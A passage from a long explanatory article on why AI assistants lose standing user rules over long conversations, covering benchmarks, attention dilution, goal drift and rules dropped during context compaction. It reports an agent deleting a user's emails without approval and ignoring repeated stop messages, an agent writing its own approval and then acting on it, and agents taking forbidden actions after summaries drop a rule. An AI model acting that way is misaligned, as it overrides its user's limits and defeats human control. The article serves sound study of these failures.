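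However, the models had to summarise the session or answer a question about those items at every turn. GPT-4o often repeated the items word for word, which added new copies of them to the chat. The experiment is good evidence that a model can still find and state something from the start of a very long chat, but weak evidence about whether it will keep following a rule such as "no lists", which it can recall and still break.

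### Why the results differ

Conversation length explains part of the disagreement. StateTrack-Bench's flat average goes only to turn 12, and the follow-up shows lower scores at turn 50 for all three models. But the follow-up used only 40 scenarios, and GPT-5.4's decline from turn 20 to turn 50 amounts to four of them. Zhu and Yuan also tested the six models other than Gemini on numerical, format and logical rules, scoring only whether the model followed the rule. Compliance was 94.4% at turn 12 (68 of 72), 95.8% at turn 30 (69 of 72) and 90.3% at turn 50 (65 of 72). GPT-5.4's compliance did not decline between turns 12 and 50 in that test. If these models' compliance with a single rule decays over 50 turns, it decays much less than the SEQUOR average.

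The number of rules also matters. StateTrack-Bench mostly tests one rule at a time, and SEQUOR's smaller declines also come from tests with one fixed rule. When Zhu and Yuan tested two rules at once, the models obeyed both in 26 of 34 outputs (76.5%), though Gemini produced five of the eight failures.

Numerical rules are also harder to keep than some other kinds. In the six-model check, the models followed them in 19 of 24 cases (79.2%) at turn 50, and all five failures involved counting something within the reply. A user who sets a word limit can therefore expect more trouble than one who asks for replies in French.

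Assistants are worst at following preferences that the user mentions but doesn't state as instructions. Zhao, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Recognize Your Preferences?*, built PrefEval, a set of 3,000 preferences paired with questions. For example, a user says "I don't like jazz" and, after many unrelated turns taken from real chats, asks what to do in New Orleans. The researchers chose questions for which a generic answer would probably go against the preference.

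Most of the models tested followed the user's preference less than 10% of the time after 10 turns. On restaurant questions, Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell from 7% after 10 turns to 2% after 300, and o1-preview fell from 50% to 14%, while Gemini 1.5 Pro rose from 7% to 9%. These models are old, but *Towards Natural Personalization* (March 2026) found that even capable models still followed preferences less well as the context grew.

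"I don't like jazz" states a preference without telling the assistant what to do, so it is not a standing rule in the sense used here. The model has to infer that the remark applies to a travel question. At 10 turns, scores rose sharply when the prompt reminded the models to consider the user's preferences, so without the reminder they had often failed to act on a remark that was still available to them. PrefEval shows what can happen when a user hints at a rule instead of stating it, but its very low scores don't measure how quickly models stop following explicit instructions.

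PrefEval also seems to contradict SEQUOR on the effect of adding rules. Claude 3 Sonnet followed a user's first preference more often when the user later stated others on different topics. In a separate test, a preference was also followed more often when the user had earlier stated a conflicting one. Zhao and colleagues conjecture that extra statements draw the model's attention to preferences in general. But they scored only one preference per chat, while SEQUOR requires a reply to satisfy every rule at once. Adding rules could make each one more noticeable and still make it harder to follow them all.

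Wording may contribute too. Zhu and Yuan describe the user as stating the rule, but in their appendix template they put it in the system prompt and add that it applies to every response, whatever the topic. A casual request such as "no lists, please" might not last as long.

The choice of models may also explain some of the gap. SEQUOR's average comes mostly from open-weight models, several of them small, while StateTrack-Bench tested mainly larger and newer ones. The two tests have no model in common, so we can't tell how much this difference matters. Results for the same model name can also conflict. Gemini 3.1 Pro was by far the weakest model on StateTrack-Bench but the best of 14 on Xu and colleagues' code-checked tasks. Its poor score may come from the particular preview version or the test settings, so it isn't enough to conclude that the model is bad at keeping rules. None of these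 tests includes Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra or Gemini 4.

### Tasks that arrive in pieces

Laban and Hayashi split 600 complete tasks, such as writing a function or solving a word problem, into pieces that a simulated user revealed one per turn. The model had to assemble the full task as it went along. People often cite the paper as evidence that assistants get worse in long chats, but it does not measure whether they gradually stop following a standing rule.

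Fifteen models, including GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, performed 39% worse on average when they received a task in pieces over several messages than when they received it all at once. When the researchers put all the pieces into a single message, the models kept about 95% of their original performance, so rewording the tasks was not the main cause of the drop. The models tended to guess at missing details, offer a solution too early and then stick to it.

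The drop already appeared in conversations of two turns, so it is hard to describe as fading over a long chat. The experiment is more useful here for showing why tests need repeating. The researchers ran every task ten times, and in the piecemeal chats the gap between a model's best and worst runs on the same task averaged about 50 points. A tester who runs each long chat only once could easily mistake such variation for decay.

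Microsoft's *Lost in Conversation* makes the code public, and researchers have since run similar tests on newer models. According to The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy*, Laban's team found in early 2026 that the average loss had shrunk from 39% to 33%, and that some models lost only 10% to 20% on Python tasks. In July 2026, *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent* reported losses of up to about 30% when users changed what they wanted during the chat. DeepSeek V3.2 was among the worst affected.

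*You Changed Your Mind, The Model Didn't* (October 2026) found that spreading a task over several turns still lowered the accuracy of eight models by 36 points on average. On programming tasks, however, GPT-5.6 and DeepSeek-V4 kept at least 85% accuracy in every multi-turn condition. In the same experiment, users proposed a change to the task and then accepted or rejected it. Accuracy fell by a further 5.6 points when the user accepted the change and by 8.1 when the user rejected it, even though rejecting it left the task unchanged. A script for testing decay should therefore never have the user suggest dropping the rule, because any later fall might come from that suggestion instead of the length of the chat.

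## Finding out why a rule stopped working

Suppose an assistant avoids lists in 27 of 30 chats at turn 1 but in only 15 of 30 at turn 50. Several causes could explain the drop. The rule's text may no longer reach the model, or it may have little influence among 40,000 other tokens. The assistant may have used a list once and then copied its own mistake. The rule may also be of a kind that fades quickly. To tell these causes apart, a tester changes one feature of the chat at a time and checks whether compliance changes.

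The easiest check is to repeat the turn-50 request in a fresh chat, directly after the rule, because some requests make a rule hard to follow at any point in a chat. *Did You Forget What I Asked?* (2026) tested three models on more than 8,000 single-turn prompts and found that compliance with formatting rules fell by 2% to 21% when the model also had another task to do. Compliance fell most for rules about the end of the reply, so "End every reply with 'Thank you for asking'" is at particular risk.

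### Stating a rule and following it

A model that breaks a rule may have lost it or may still be able to state it. To tell which, Zhu and Yuan make two copies of the conversation at the tested turn. In one, the user sends the next ordinary request and a judge scores the reply. In the other, the user asks the model to list every instruction currently in force. Because the copies are separate, the list can't remind the model of the rule in the scored chat.

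In the main test, with chats of up to 12 turns, seven models produced 79 failures in 875 replies. In 70 of those failures (88.6%), the model could still state the rule. Gemini 3.1 Pro produced 47 of the failures. The other six models could still state the rule in 27 of their 32 failures (84.4%, with a 95% interval from 68% to 93%).

The "recalled but violated" failures are based on the joint score, so they include replies that obeyed the rule but missed the immediate request. Zhu and Yuan scored the two separately in a smaller check of 70 replies, and their figures imply that 17 of the 30 failed replies had obeyed the rule. If the main test had a similar mix, many of its "recalled but violated" cases were not violations, so they are weak evidence that models usually remember a rule and disregard it.

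Recall also looked very different in the smaller check, where the models could state the rule in only three of the 13 cases in which they broke it. The other ten cases all came from Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which also failed nine times to state a rule they were following. In one of those nine cases, Claude refused to state the rule in one copy while following it in the other. A failed recall test doesn't prove that the rule is missing, because the test template puts the rule in the system prompt, which some assistants tend not to reveal. It is also hard to explain why Gemini stated the rule in 43 of its 47 failures in the main test but in none of its ten cases in the smaller one.

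The 50-turn check of the six models other than Gemini gives cleaner evidence, because code scored only whether the reply followed the rule. In all seven failures at turn 50, five of which were counting errors, the model could state the rule. A model that can state that its reply must be exactly 40 words but writes 43 may have been trying to comply, and that problem needs a different fix from ignoring the limit.

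A larger study, *Models Recall What They Violate* (2026), found a similar pattern. Models developed ideas from a written brief over several turns, then were asked to restate the brief. Their restatements were 97.3% accurate on average, and all 1,423 runs with a complete restatement scored at least 80%, but the models still broke some of the brief's constraints. The study does not establish why. Possible causes include resolving conflicts between instructions badly, giving the latest message too much weight, and putting too much emphasis on impressive output.

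If the model passes a recall test, the product probably hasn't cut the rule from the conversation or lost it in a summary. The test should ask for the rule's exact wording, since a model could infer "no lists" from forty replies that contain no lists. If the model fails, developers can check the text their application sent. Users of consumer products usually can't, but they can ask about another instruction from the same early message. If the model can't state that one either, the product has probably dropped that part of the chat.

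### Dilution of attention

A rule can still be present but have less influence than it did at the start. One possible reason is the way language models combine information.

A model writes its reply one token at a time. To produce each token, it draws on all the tokens before it through components called attention heads. A head gives each earlier token a score and converts the scores into weights that add up to 1. The larger a token's weight, the more of its information the head passes on. If token *j* has the score *s*ⱼ, its weight is

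*a*ⱼ = exp(*s*ⱼ) / (sum of exp(*s*ₖ) over all available tokens *k*).

If every token has the same attention score, a rule of *P* tokens followed by *t* others receives *P* / (*P* + *t*) of the total attention, a share that shrinks roughly as 1/*t* in a long chat. A 200-token rule gets 10% of the attention in a conversation of 2,000 tokens and 0.5% in one of 40,000.

Trained models do not spread attention evenly and can offset some of this dilution. For the rule to keep 10% of the attention at 40,000 tokens, each of its tokens needs a score about 3.1 higher than the others, which gives it about 22 times the weight (exp(3.1) ≈ 22). Whether a model raises those scores as the chat grows has to be measured.

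Li and colleagues, whose drift experiment appears above, followed one attention head of LLaMA2-7B through 12 conversations and added up its weights on the system prompt. This share of attention stayed almost constant while the model wrote a reply but dropped sharply from one turn to the next. Under uniform attention, it would decline smoothly with every new token.

Li and colleagues explain this pattern geometrically. In a simplified model, generated tokens stay within the same narrow region of the model's internal space as the prompt, while a user's messages can introduce new directions. If this holds for current assistants, ten short exchanges should weaken a rule more than one long reply with the same number of tokens. But the evidence linking this pattern to rule-breaking is thin. The attention data come from one head of a 7-billion-parameter model, while the drift curve comes mainly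 from a 70-billion-parameter one. Li and colleagues also say that they observed the two effects together but did not show that one causes the other.

Xiang (2026), in *A Conditional No-Hair Theorem for Transformers*, measured the prompt's influence in another way. Xiang gave a model two different prompts, followed both with the same human-written text, and compared the model's hidden states, the internal numbers it uses to predict the next token. Since the later text was identical, any remaining difference had to come from the prompts. Xiang calls this trace the prompt's imprint.

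The imprint faded roughly as *t* to the power −α. Beyond the first layers of the trained models, α was mostly between 0.55 and 0.7. With α = 0.6, about 25% of the imprint remains when the text becomes ten times as long, compared with 10% if the imprint shrank as 1/*t*. A bigger difference between prompts left a larger imprint at first, but the imprint faded at the same rate whether the prompts were two unrelated sentences or two sentences that differed by one word.

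To test whether dilution caused the fading, Xiang raised the attention scores of the prompt's tokens by just enough to cancel the dilution under uniform attention. In the 11th layer of the small model Pythia-160m, α fell from 0.65 to 0.25. An equally strong boost to a stretch of later text lowered α only to 0.53. This is good evidence that dilution causes the imprint to fade in this model, although the intervention also made the model worse at predicting text.

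The paper's theorem supports a much weaker conclusion about real chats than its title suggests. If the later text is held fixed and certain technical conditions hold, the prompt's influence must eventually fade about as fast as 1/*t*, apart from logarithmic factors, but this can take a very long time. The proof relies on a ceiling for the rule's share of attention, which depends on the gap between the highest and lowest attention scores. In early layers of the trained Pythia-160m, that gap was typically 17 or more. At a gap of 17, the ceiling for a 200-token rule would fall below 100% only after almost five billion tokens. The theorem does not predict the measured exponents of 0.55 to 0.7.

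These measurements also cover only about 2,000 tokens, in models with at most 1.5 billion parameters that had not been trained to follow instructions. A rule may keep working as its imprint fades, since even a weak imprint might be enough to prevent a list. Attention weights are also an unreliable measure of influence. Xiang found that trained models put much of their attention on tokens such as the first one, which carry little information about the particular prompt, and that information from the prompt also reaches later tokens indirectly through the text in between.

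A tester can check for the effect of length without access to the model's internals. If dilution is the cause, extra text should weaken the rule even in a chat with few turns. The tester can state the rule, paste in a long report with no lists, and then send the request that failed at turn 50. If compliance drops to about the level seen at turn 50, length alone can explain the decay. This test can separate the effect of length from that of the model's own earlier mistakes, but not dilution from other effects of length.

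### Copying earlier replies

An assistant's replies become part of the text it receives, so they can reinforce a rule or weaken it. Xiang let models write freely and had a simple classifier read only the generated text. After 512 tokens, the classifier could still identify the language of the original prompt 81% to 84% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. It could no longer detect a changed detail, a paraphrase or the genre. A rule such as "reply in French" may last because each French reply makes the next one more likely to be in French. Similarly, a bulleted reply could make another more likely.

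Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) separated this effect from the effect of length in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*. They gave models a dictionary that assigned a number to each word. At every turn, the user supplied a word and the model had to add that word's number to a running total. Nearly all the models were almost perfect on the first turn, but even the best model in the initial test, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of completing 15 turns without a mistake.

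The researchers then edited the chat history so that a chosen share of the model's earlier answers was wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. Even with no errors in the history, smaller models were less accurate than at the start, which shows that length itself had an effect. At the same length, more errors in the history lowered accuracy further, an effect the researchers call self-conditioning.

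Larger models handled long histories better, but not past mistakes. Kimi K2, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-235B were almost perfect at turn 100 when the history was correct, but their accuracy fell as the researchers added errors to it. The accuracy of Qwen3 models that reason before answering did not fall in this way, even when every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning makes these models less likely to continue a pattern, or that they work more independently because the history omits their earlier reasoning. Keeping a running total is quite different from following a rule about lists, so the effect may be larger or smaller for such rules.

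Studies of goal drift test something closer to a standing rule. In *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) gave AI agents a goal in the system prompt and then exposed them to competing goals. The best agent, built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, kept to its goal almost perfectly for more than 100,000 tokens in the hardest setting, but every model drifted to some extent. Drift correlated with a growing tendency to continue patterns in the context.

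In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) repeated one of these tests with newer models. Each model managed a simulated investment fund and had to maximise profit, while messages and news pressed it to favour companies with low emissions. GPT-5.1, GPT-5-mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-235B showed almost no drift over 30 steps, but the older GPT-4o-mini did drift.

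The researchers then had the newer models take over from GPT-4o-mini after it had drifted. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash continued in the wrong direction and generally drifted further. The reasoning versions of Gemini and Claude usually identified the correct goal but had trouble acting on it. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini reliably returned to it. Across all the trading experiments, only GPT-5.1 consistently resisted drift. If a user switches to a better model mid-chat, the new model may therefore continue the old one's mistakes.

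Menon and colleagues also tested what happens when the instruction changes but the history does not. Each model pursued profit for 15 steps, then the researchers rewrote the system prompt to require low emissions. Qwen3-235B and the standard Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing profit. The GPT and Gemini models switched, and Claude with reasoning turned on switched in most runs. Similarly, if someone edits their custom instructions and returns to an old chat, the model could keep following the old instructions.

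Some apparent drift came from an incomplete system prompt. GPT-5-mini did not fully follow the prompt when it failed to specify that the whole budget, including shares the fund already held, had to serve the goal. It followed the prompt consistently once this was stated. A tester should therefore try a more explicit version of the rule before blaming the chat history. A model's tendency to prioritize the system prompt over a user's message poorly predicted its resistance to drift. Qwen3-235B ranked just behind the two GPT-5 models on a test of this tendency, but when given a chat history that was already drifting, it readily continued the drift.

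To test whether the model is copying its earlier replies, developers can edit the history through the API while keeping its length about the same. They replace each bulleted reply with the same content in paragraphs, then send the test request again. If the model now avoids lists, its earlier lists were probably part of the problem. Users of a chat product can approximate this test, where the product allows it, by returning to the point just before the first list and continuing from there, though this also shortens the chat.

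Copying and length can act together, so it helps to test both. In an invented example, a model follows a rule against lists in 90% of short chats and 84% of long ones when no earlier replies contain lists. When several earlier replies do, compliance is 62% in short chats and 50% in long ones. Earlier lists lower compliance by 28 to 34 percentage points and length lowers it by 6 to 12, so removing those lists would help more than shortening the chat.

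Looking at unedited chats is less informative, because violations often cluster both when a model copies its own earlier replies and when a chat happens to contain more requests that invite lists.

### Requirements and prohibitions

In the same chat, some rules fail while others hold. *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents* (Gamage, 2026) attributes this to whether a rule requires or prohibits something. Gamage ran 4,416 trials on 12 models in March and April 2026.

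In each trial, the model investigated a fault in a web application and, at turn 2, read a file containing eight formatting rules. Three were requirements, such as including the incident number INC-08453 in every reply, and five were prohibitions, such as never using bullet points. After several messages telling the model to continue, the user asked for a detailed written summary of the incident at turn 5, 10, 13, 16, 20 or 25. Code checked that summary against all eight rules.

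In some trials, Gamage also added long descriptions of software tools to the context. The per-rule figures here come from the trials without them, so they measure decay in an ordinary session. Mistral Large 3 obeyed the rule against bullet points 73% of the time at turn 5, 33% at turn 16 and 20% at turn 25, but it included the incident number every time. Gemma 4 31B broke none of the eight rules in 178 trials, so compliance doesn't inevitably decline over a long chat.

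The study has results for individual rules from only four models. For the three models other than Gemma, compliance changed between turn 5 and turn 25 as follows. Each figure is based on 30 trials.

| Rule | Mistral Large 3 | Nemotron 120B | Qwen 3.5 397B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **Requirements** | | | |
| End with a fixed marker | 100% → 100% | 43% → 87% | 47% → 33% |
| Begin with "STATUS:" | 100% → 100% | 57% → 100% | 100% → 100% |
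| Include the incident number | 100% → 100% | 37% → 100% | 100% → 100% |
| **Prohibitions** | | | |
| No bullet points | 73% → 20% | 77% → 63% | 60% → 10% |
| No code blocks | 100% → 53% | 100% → 100% | 100% → 93% |
| No headers | 100% → 87% | 100% → 100% | 100% → 100% |
| No first person | 100% → 97% | 100% → 97% | 100% → 93% |
| Never use "however" | 100% → 100% | 100% → 97% | 100% → 100% |

These results support a narrower claim than the one in the paper's title. All three models did badly on the rule against bullet points, and Mistral's compliance with the rule against code blocks also fell a long way. Most of the other prohibitions held. Qwen followed the requirement to end with a fixed marker in fewer than half the trials at every depth, much less often than it followed four of the five prohibitions.

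The task may account for part of the gap. Technical summaries often use bullet points, and incident reports normally include an incident number. Gamage labelled both rules "hard" to rule out difficulty as an explanation, but did not measure how often each model would have followed them without being told. Earlier, Huang and colleagues found similar overall failure rates for the two kinds of rule, but lower compliance with rules that went against a model's habits. The bullet-point rule may therefore have failed because it went against a strong habit. Later summaries may also have been longer, and the analysis does not adjust for length.

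Gamage favours dilution as the explanation because the rules file at turn 2 competes with more and more text. Gamage could not observe attention weights, so this is an inference. Gamage acknowledges that the difference could also come from the model copying its earlier replies. When the model obeys a requirement, such as putting "STATUS:" at the top, each reply contains a visible example to copy. When it obeys a ban on bullet points, the reply contains no such reminder, and any reply that breaks the ban sets a bad example.

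Nemotron's results fit copying better than dilution in one respect, because its compliance with all three requirements rose between turn 5 and turn 25. Dilution alone can't explain a rise, but a model that copies its own replies could comply more consistently once the required text had appeared in them a few times. Gamage instead treats Nemotron's poor early compliance as evidence that copying can't be the whole explanation. Both could be true, and separating them would require tests with edited histories.

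The study also doesn't show that rules about actions decay in the same way. All eight rules concerned formatting or wording, and every trial used the same debugging scenario. "Never delete a file without asking" is also a prohibition, but an assistant that asks before each deletion leaves visible examples of compliance, so the rule could decay at a quite different rate from one about bullet points.

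A tester can check whether the form of a rule matters by writing it as a prohibition and as a positive instruction. Half the chats get "Never use lists" and the other half get "Write every reply entirely in paragraphs", followed by the same requests. Both versions rule out lists, so a difference in how long the model follows them would suggest that the wording matters. If they decay at the same rate, the model's habit of using lists is the more likely cause.

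### From symptom to likely cause

More than one row can apply to the same chat.

| What the tester sees | Likely cause |
| --- | --- |
| The same request breaks the rule as often in a fresh chat | A difficult request or a strong habit, not decay |
| The model can't state the rule or other instructions from the same message | The product cut or summarized that part of the chat; a refusal to reveal instructions can look the same |
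| The model states the rule correctly but miscounts | Trouble carrying out the rule |
| A more explicit wording restores compliance | An ambiguous rule |
| Adding long, list-free text to a short chat lowers compliance | Dilution or another effect of length |
| Replacing earlier violations restores compliance at the same length | Copying of earlier replies |
| "Never use lists" fades faster than "write in paragraphs" | The form of the rule, possibly because of copying |

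## Checking which rules survive when a conversation is summarized

In February 2026 Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, asked the AI agent OpenClaw to go through an email inbox and suggest what to archive or delete. OpenClaw is an open-source program that runs on the user's own computer and lets a language model operate other software. Yue added "don't action until I tell you to", but OpenClaw started deleting emails without waiting.

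In Yue's account, which Willison (2026) reproduced, the instruction had worked on a small test inbox. The real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, and the instruction disappeared in the process. Yue's screenshots show the messages "Do not do that", "Stop don't do anything" and "STOP OPENCLAW", sent within about three minutes, while the agent kept issuing commands. Yue then ran to the Mac mini that hosted the agent and stopped it there.

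Reports differ on the damage. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* reports hundreds of deleted emails, while AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026), based on Business Insider's report, mentions only an attempt to delete them. Yue's post had nearly 10 million views by early March, according to Fortune (2026).

Compaction probably isn't the whole explanation. Yue had tried beforehand to remove every "be proactive" instruction from the agent's files, but told another user that one might have remained. A lost instruction also can't explain why the agent ignored the later messages telling it to stop. Tom's Hardware's *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director* reports that readers pointed out OpenClaw's built-in stop command, which is the word "stop" on its own. None of the three messages was just that word.

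### What happens during compaction

Tirmazi, Bishop and colleagues (2026), in *Context Compaction Theory*, traced the process in the code of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Claude Code, Gemini CLI and OpenCode follow the same basic steps:

1. The program counts the tokens in the conversation. Compaction starts when the count crosses a threshold set somewhat below the context window.
2. The program sends the model the whole history, followed by a fixed prompt that asks for a summary.
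3. The summary replaces the history. The system prompt stays in place, because the program adds it to every request anyway.
4. Work continues from the summary. When the context fills up again, the program summarizes the old summary together with everything that has happened since.

Some tools try cheaper measures first. Claude Code compresses long outputs from other programs, for example, and OpenCode can delete old ones.

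In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that three summarizing setups reduced 100,000-token conversation histories to summaries averaging roughly 350 to 860 tokens. Summaries of 10,000-token histories were nearly the same length, so longer conversations lose a larger share of their content. The model must also choose what to keep before it knows what the user will ask next.

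The summarizing prompt influences that choice. Anthropic's default prompt instructs the model to include anything that would help it continue the task, such as the task's current state and next steps, and doesn't mention the user's rules. OpenClaw uses a prompt called Pi, which has a separate heading for constraints and preferences. If Yue's copy used that prompt, the summary had an obvious place for the instruction.

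Later summaries can't restore a rule that an earlier one dropped, because the program builds them from the earlier summary, not the original conversation. Most agents do keep the full history on disk, but rereading it for every request would be slow and expensive. Tirmazi and colleagues calculated that writing a new 100,000-token summary of an 800,000-token history would take about 26 minutes and cost $13 at Claude Fable 5's prices.

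A rule dropped from the summary can still reach the model if the user repeats it or the agent finds it in a project file. Some products also let the model open the old transcript. *The locked chat* (EshAlora, 2026) described a very long Claude chat in which a system note gave the location of the full text after each of four compactions. After a later compaction, in September 2026, Claude Opus 5.5 could not read the older text. That user lost story events rather than rules, but a model would have even less reason to look up a rule if the summary contained no sign of it.

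### Reconstructing the inbox incident

Wang and colleagues tested Yue's explanation in August 2026. They filled a mailbox with 460 emails, about 157,000 tokens, and had the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b suggest deletions under the rule "don't act until I tell you to". The deletion tool didn't require approval, so only the rule kept the model from deleting emails. Once the context passed 100,000 tokens, the model summarized it using OpenClaw's prompt. A scripted user then sent a neutral message such as "Keep going."

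Before compaction, the agent deleted nothing in any of the 100 sessions. Afterwards, it deleted emails without approval in 30 of them. It did so in 28 of the 75 sessions where the summary omitted the rule (37%) and in 2 of the 25 where the summary kept it (8%).

The researchers reran the sessions from the same summaries and mailbox state, but restated the rule in the first message after compaction. The number of sessions with unauthorised deletions fell from 30 to 13, which is the best evidence that the missing rule mattered. In one of the 13, the agent wrote its own statement of approval and then acted on it. In another, it asked for confirmation and called the deletion tool at the same time.

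Restating the rule may not have been enough, because a summary can change the task as well as drop the rule. In one session that Wang and colleagues print, the summary changed the user's request for suggestions into a task of deleting promotional and spam emails, which gives an agent reading it a goal the user never set.

The 100 sessions contain only 20 separate summaries, because they came from 20 runs that were each summarized once and then continued with five different messages. The rule survived in 5 of the 20 summaries, with a 95% interval of about 11% to 47%. The "none before compaction" result also comes from 20 separate runs, so it is compatible with a true rate of up to about 16%.

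### CONPACT: survival of inserted rules

To test more rules and more summarizers, Wang and colleagues built a test suite called CONPACT. They wrote 15 standing rules, three in each of five categories: limits on actions, limits on what information to reveal, working procedures, preferences between equally good options, and the form of the reply. Each test adds one rule to a user message in a history of about 100,000 tokens, compacts the history, and has GPT-5.4 judge whether the substance of the rule remains. A person labelled 50 of the results without seeing the judge's verdicts, and all 50 labels matched.

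The histories are of three types. The first is a set of real ChatGPT conversations joined end to end, with 257 user messages on average. The second is several sessions of a tool-using agent, also joined together, and the third is a single long research task. In the standard test, the rule appears once, in the first user message, preceded by "For the rest of this session". The table gives the percentage of rules that survived.

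| Method of compaction | Tool use | Research | Joined chats |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Keep only the last five turns | 0.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| LLMLingua-2 (deletes less informative words) | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Gemma-4-E4B, Anthropic's prompt | 12.5 | 3.6 | 2.0 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, Anthropic's prompt | 2.1 | 1.1 | 3.3 |
| gpt-oss-120b, Anthropic's prompt | 18.5 | 8.4 | 1.3 |
| gpt-oss-120b, OpenClaw's prompt | 36.3 | 19.6 | 0.0 |
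| GPT-5.4-mini, Anthropic's prompt | 53.7 | 26.0 | 28.3 |
| GPT-5.4-mini, OpenClaw's prompt | 88.4 | 98.0 | 6.7 |

Wang and colleagues report an average survival of 17%, which matches the plain average of these 24 figures but is a poor forecast for any particular tool. The two methods that don't write summaries kept almost none of the rules, the open-weight summarizers averaged 9%, and GPT-5.4-mini averaged 50%, although its histories were longer, at 220,000 tokens. GPT-5.4-mini with OpenClaw's prompt kept nearly every rule in the research task and lost nearly every one in the joined chats. The joined chats are an extreme case because each history combines more than a hundred separate conversations on average, although the researchers matched them by topic. People who keep using one chat for new requests produce something similar.

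Compaction also lost most of the rules that the researchers hadn't inserted themselves. They took 126 constraints that people had written in GitHub issues (requests to fix or change software) and compacted the long sessions in which coding agents had worked on those issues. No method kept more than 28.6% of the constraints. Keeping only the last five turns preserved 17.5%, far more than it did in the other tests, because some agents had restated the constraint while working.

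Several things affected a rule's chances:

- **Position.** With gpt-oss-120b, OpenClaw's prompt and the tool-use histories, 36% of rules survived from the first user message, 57% from the middle one and 80% from the last. When the researchers halved the length of the history, these figures became 59%, 70% and 81%. The early rules gained most, which suggests that a summarizer is better at keeping what stands close to the request for a summary. People usually state standing rules at the start, where they are most likely to be lost.
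- **Wording.** With the same model and Anthropic's prompt, 9% of plainly worded rules survived. Adding "This is an important constraint:" raised this to 22%, and "For the rest of this session" raised it to 18.5%. Using both gave 24%, so the second phrase added little.
- **Repetition.** In the joined chats, stating a rule in up to about ten places helped considerably. The benefit levelled off at around 30.
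- **Length.** In the tool-use histories, survival reached about 90% when the whole history was only 10,000 tokens long.

### What summaries lose in real coding sessions

In *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) looked at summaries from people's actual work. In October 2026 they took 44 sessions that had been compacted at least once from SWE-chat, a collection of conversations between programmers and coding agents. Claude Sonnet 5 extracted 269 constraints that were in force just before a compaction, then judged whether each could be recovered from the next summary. It judged 81% recoverable, and a second judge, GPT-5.6 Sol, judged 75.5% recoverable.

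Losses depended heavily on the type of constraint. The summaries lost 6.2% of feature requests, such as "warn under this condition", but 36.8% of rules about what not to touch or do. They also lost 35.9% of process instructions, such as pausing for review between phases (14 of 39, with a 95% interval of roughly 23% to 52%). The second judge ranked the two riskier types in the opposite order, but both judges found much lower losses for feature requests.

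Salle and colleagues suggest that a model writing a summary focuses on what it needs to continue the task. It has to know what a feature is to build it, but it can keep working without knowing which files to leave alone. If the summary omits part of a feature request, an agent can also recover much of it from the code it has already written, while a rule about how to work, such as Yue's instruction to wait, may exist only in the conversation.

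The same researchers tracked rules through many summaries on ProgramBench, a benchmark in which an agent rebuilds an existing program from scratch. The first message contains three rules against cheating: don't copy the original, don't use the internet, and write an original implementation. The summarizing prompt included an explicit request for constraints that should persist, but on average the first summary was missing 0.92 of the three rules, the tenth 1.93 and the thirtieth 2.65.

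Averaged over all their summaries, GPT-5.3-Codex had lost 2.73 of the three rules, GPT-5.4 had lost 1.76 and Claude Opus 4.6 had lost 0.51. The GPT models usually compacted far more often than Claude, so the later points on the curve come mostly from models that lose more rules. Some of the curve's rise therefore reflects this change in the mix of models.

### How 17% and 81% can both be right

The two survival figures cover different kinds of rules. More than a third of the SWE-chat constraints were feature requests, which are part of the task itself. CONPACT excludes these because it only counts rules that can be removed while leaving the main task intact. Without feature requests, survival in SWE-chat falls from 81% to 74% (128 of 173), so the difference in definition explains only a small part of the gap between the two figures.

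Differences between the summarizers probably explain more. The SWE-chat sessions came from Claude Code and its models, while most of CONPACT's results come from open-weight models that also do badly on naturally occurring constraints. GPT-5.4-mini's results in CONPACT range from 6.7% to 98%, with some below the SWE-chat average and some above it.

CONPACT also states a rule only once, at the beginning, and nothing in the 100,000 tokens that follow refers to it. In a real session, the user may give a rule shortly before the compaction, and the agent's later work may mention or reflect it. Each of these differences makes a rule more likely to survive in SWE-chat, but nobody has varied them one at a time, so their separate effects are unknown.

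The most relevant figure for a rule like "don't delete anything until I confirm" is the loss of over a third of "do not touch" rules in real sessions, though it comes from a sample of only 44 sessions. Neither average is much use for predicting whether such a rule will survive.

### Where the rule is kept and which model summarizes

A lost rule does no harm if the agent behaves the same way without it. In June 2026, *Governance Decay* (Chen, 2026) tested whether behavior changed, using rules such as a ban on emailing anyone outside the company. The agent received the rule, did some routine work, and was then asked to do something the rule forbade. Code checked what the agent did.

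With the full history available, none of the seven models broke a rule. After the history was compacted (summarized) once, they broke one in 30% of trials. Across 27 trials per model, the rate was 59% for both DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Kimi-K2.5, 41% for GPT-5.4-mini, 30% for Qwen3.6-27B, 19% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, 4% for Gemini 3.5 Flash and 0% for GLM-5.1. When never given the rule, the models took the forbidden action 47% of the time, so compaction undid nearly two-thirds of the rule's effect.

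The increase was 50 points for arbitrary company policies and only 6 for safety norms, such as not revealing a customer's social security number. Models often respect those norms without being told, but they are less likely to do the same for a personal rule such as "name any file you want to delete and wait for my yes."

Chen also edited summaries by hand to check that the missing rule caused the violations. GLM-5.1 took the forbidden action in 60% of trials when its summary omitted the rule and in none when Chen put the rule back. It also complied in every trial with the full 5,900-token history, so length does not explain the violations in that case.

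In another experiment, one model wrote the summary and another acted on it. The table gives the percentage of trials in which the acting model broke the rule, with 15 trials per cell.

| Model that wrote the summary | DeepSeek acts | GLM acts | Claude acts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek | 93 | 53 | 33 |
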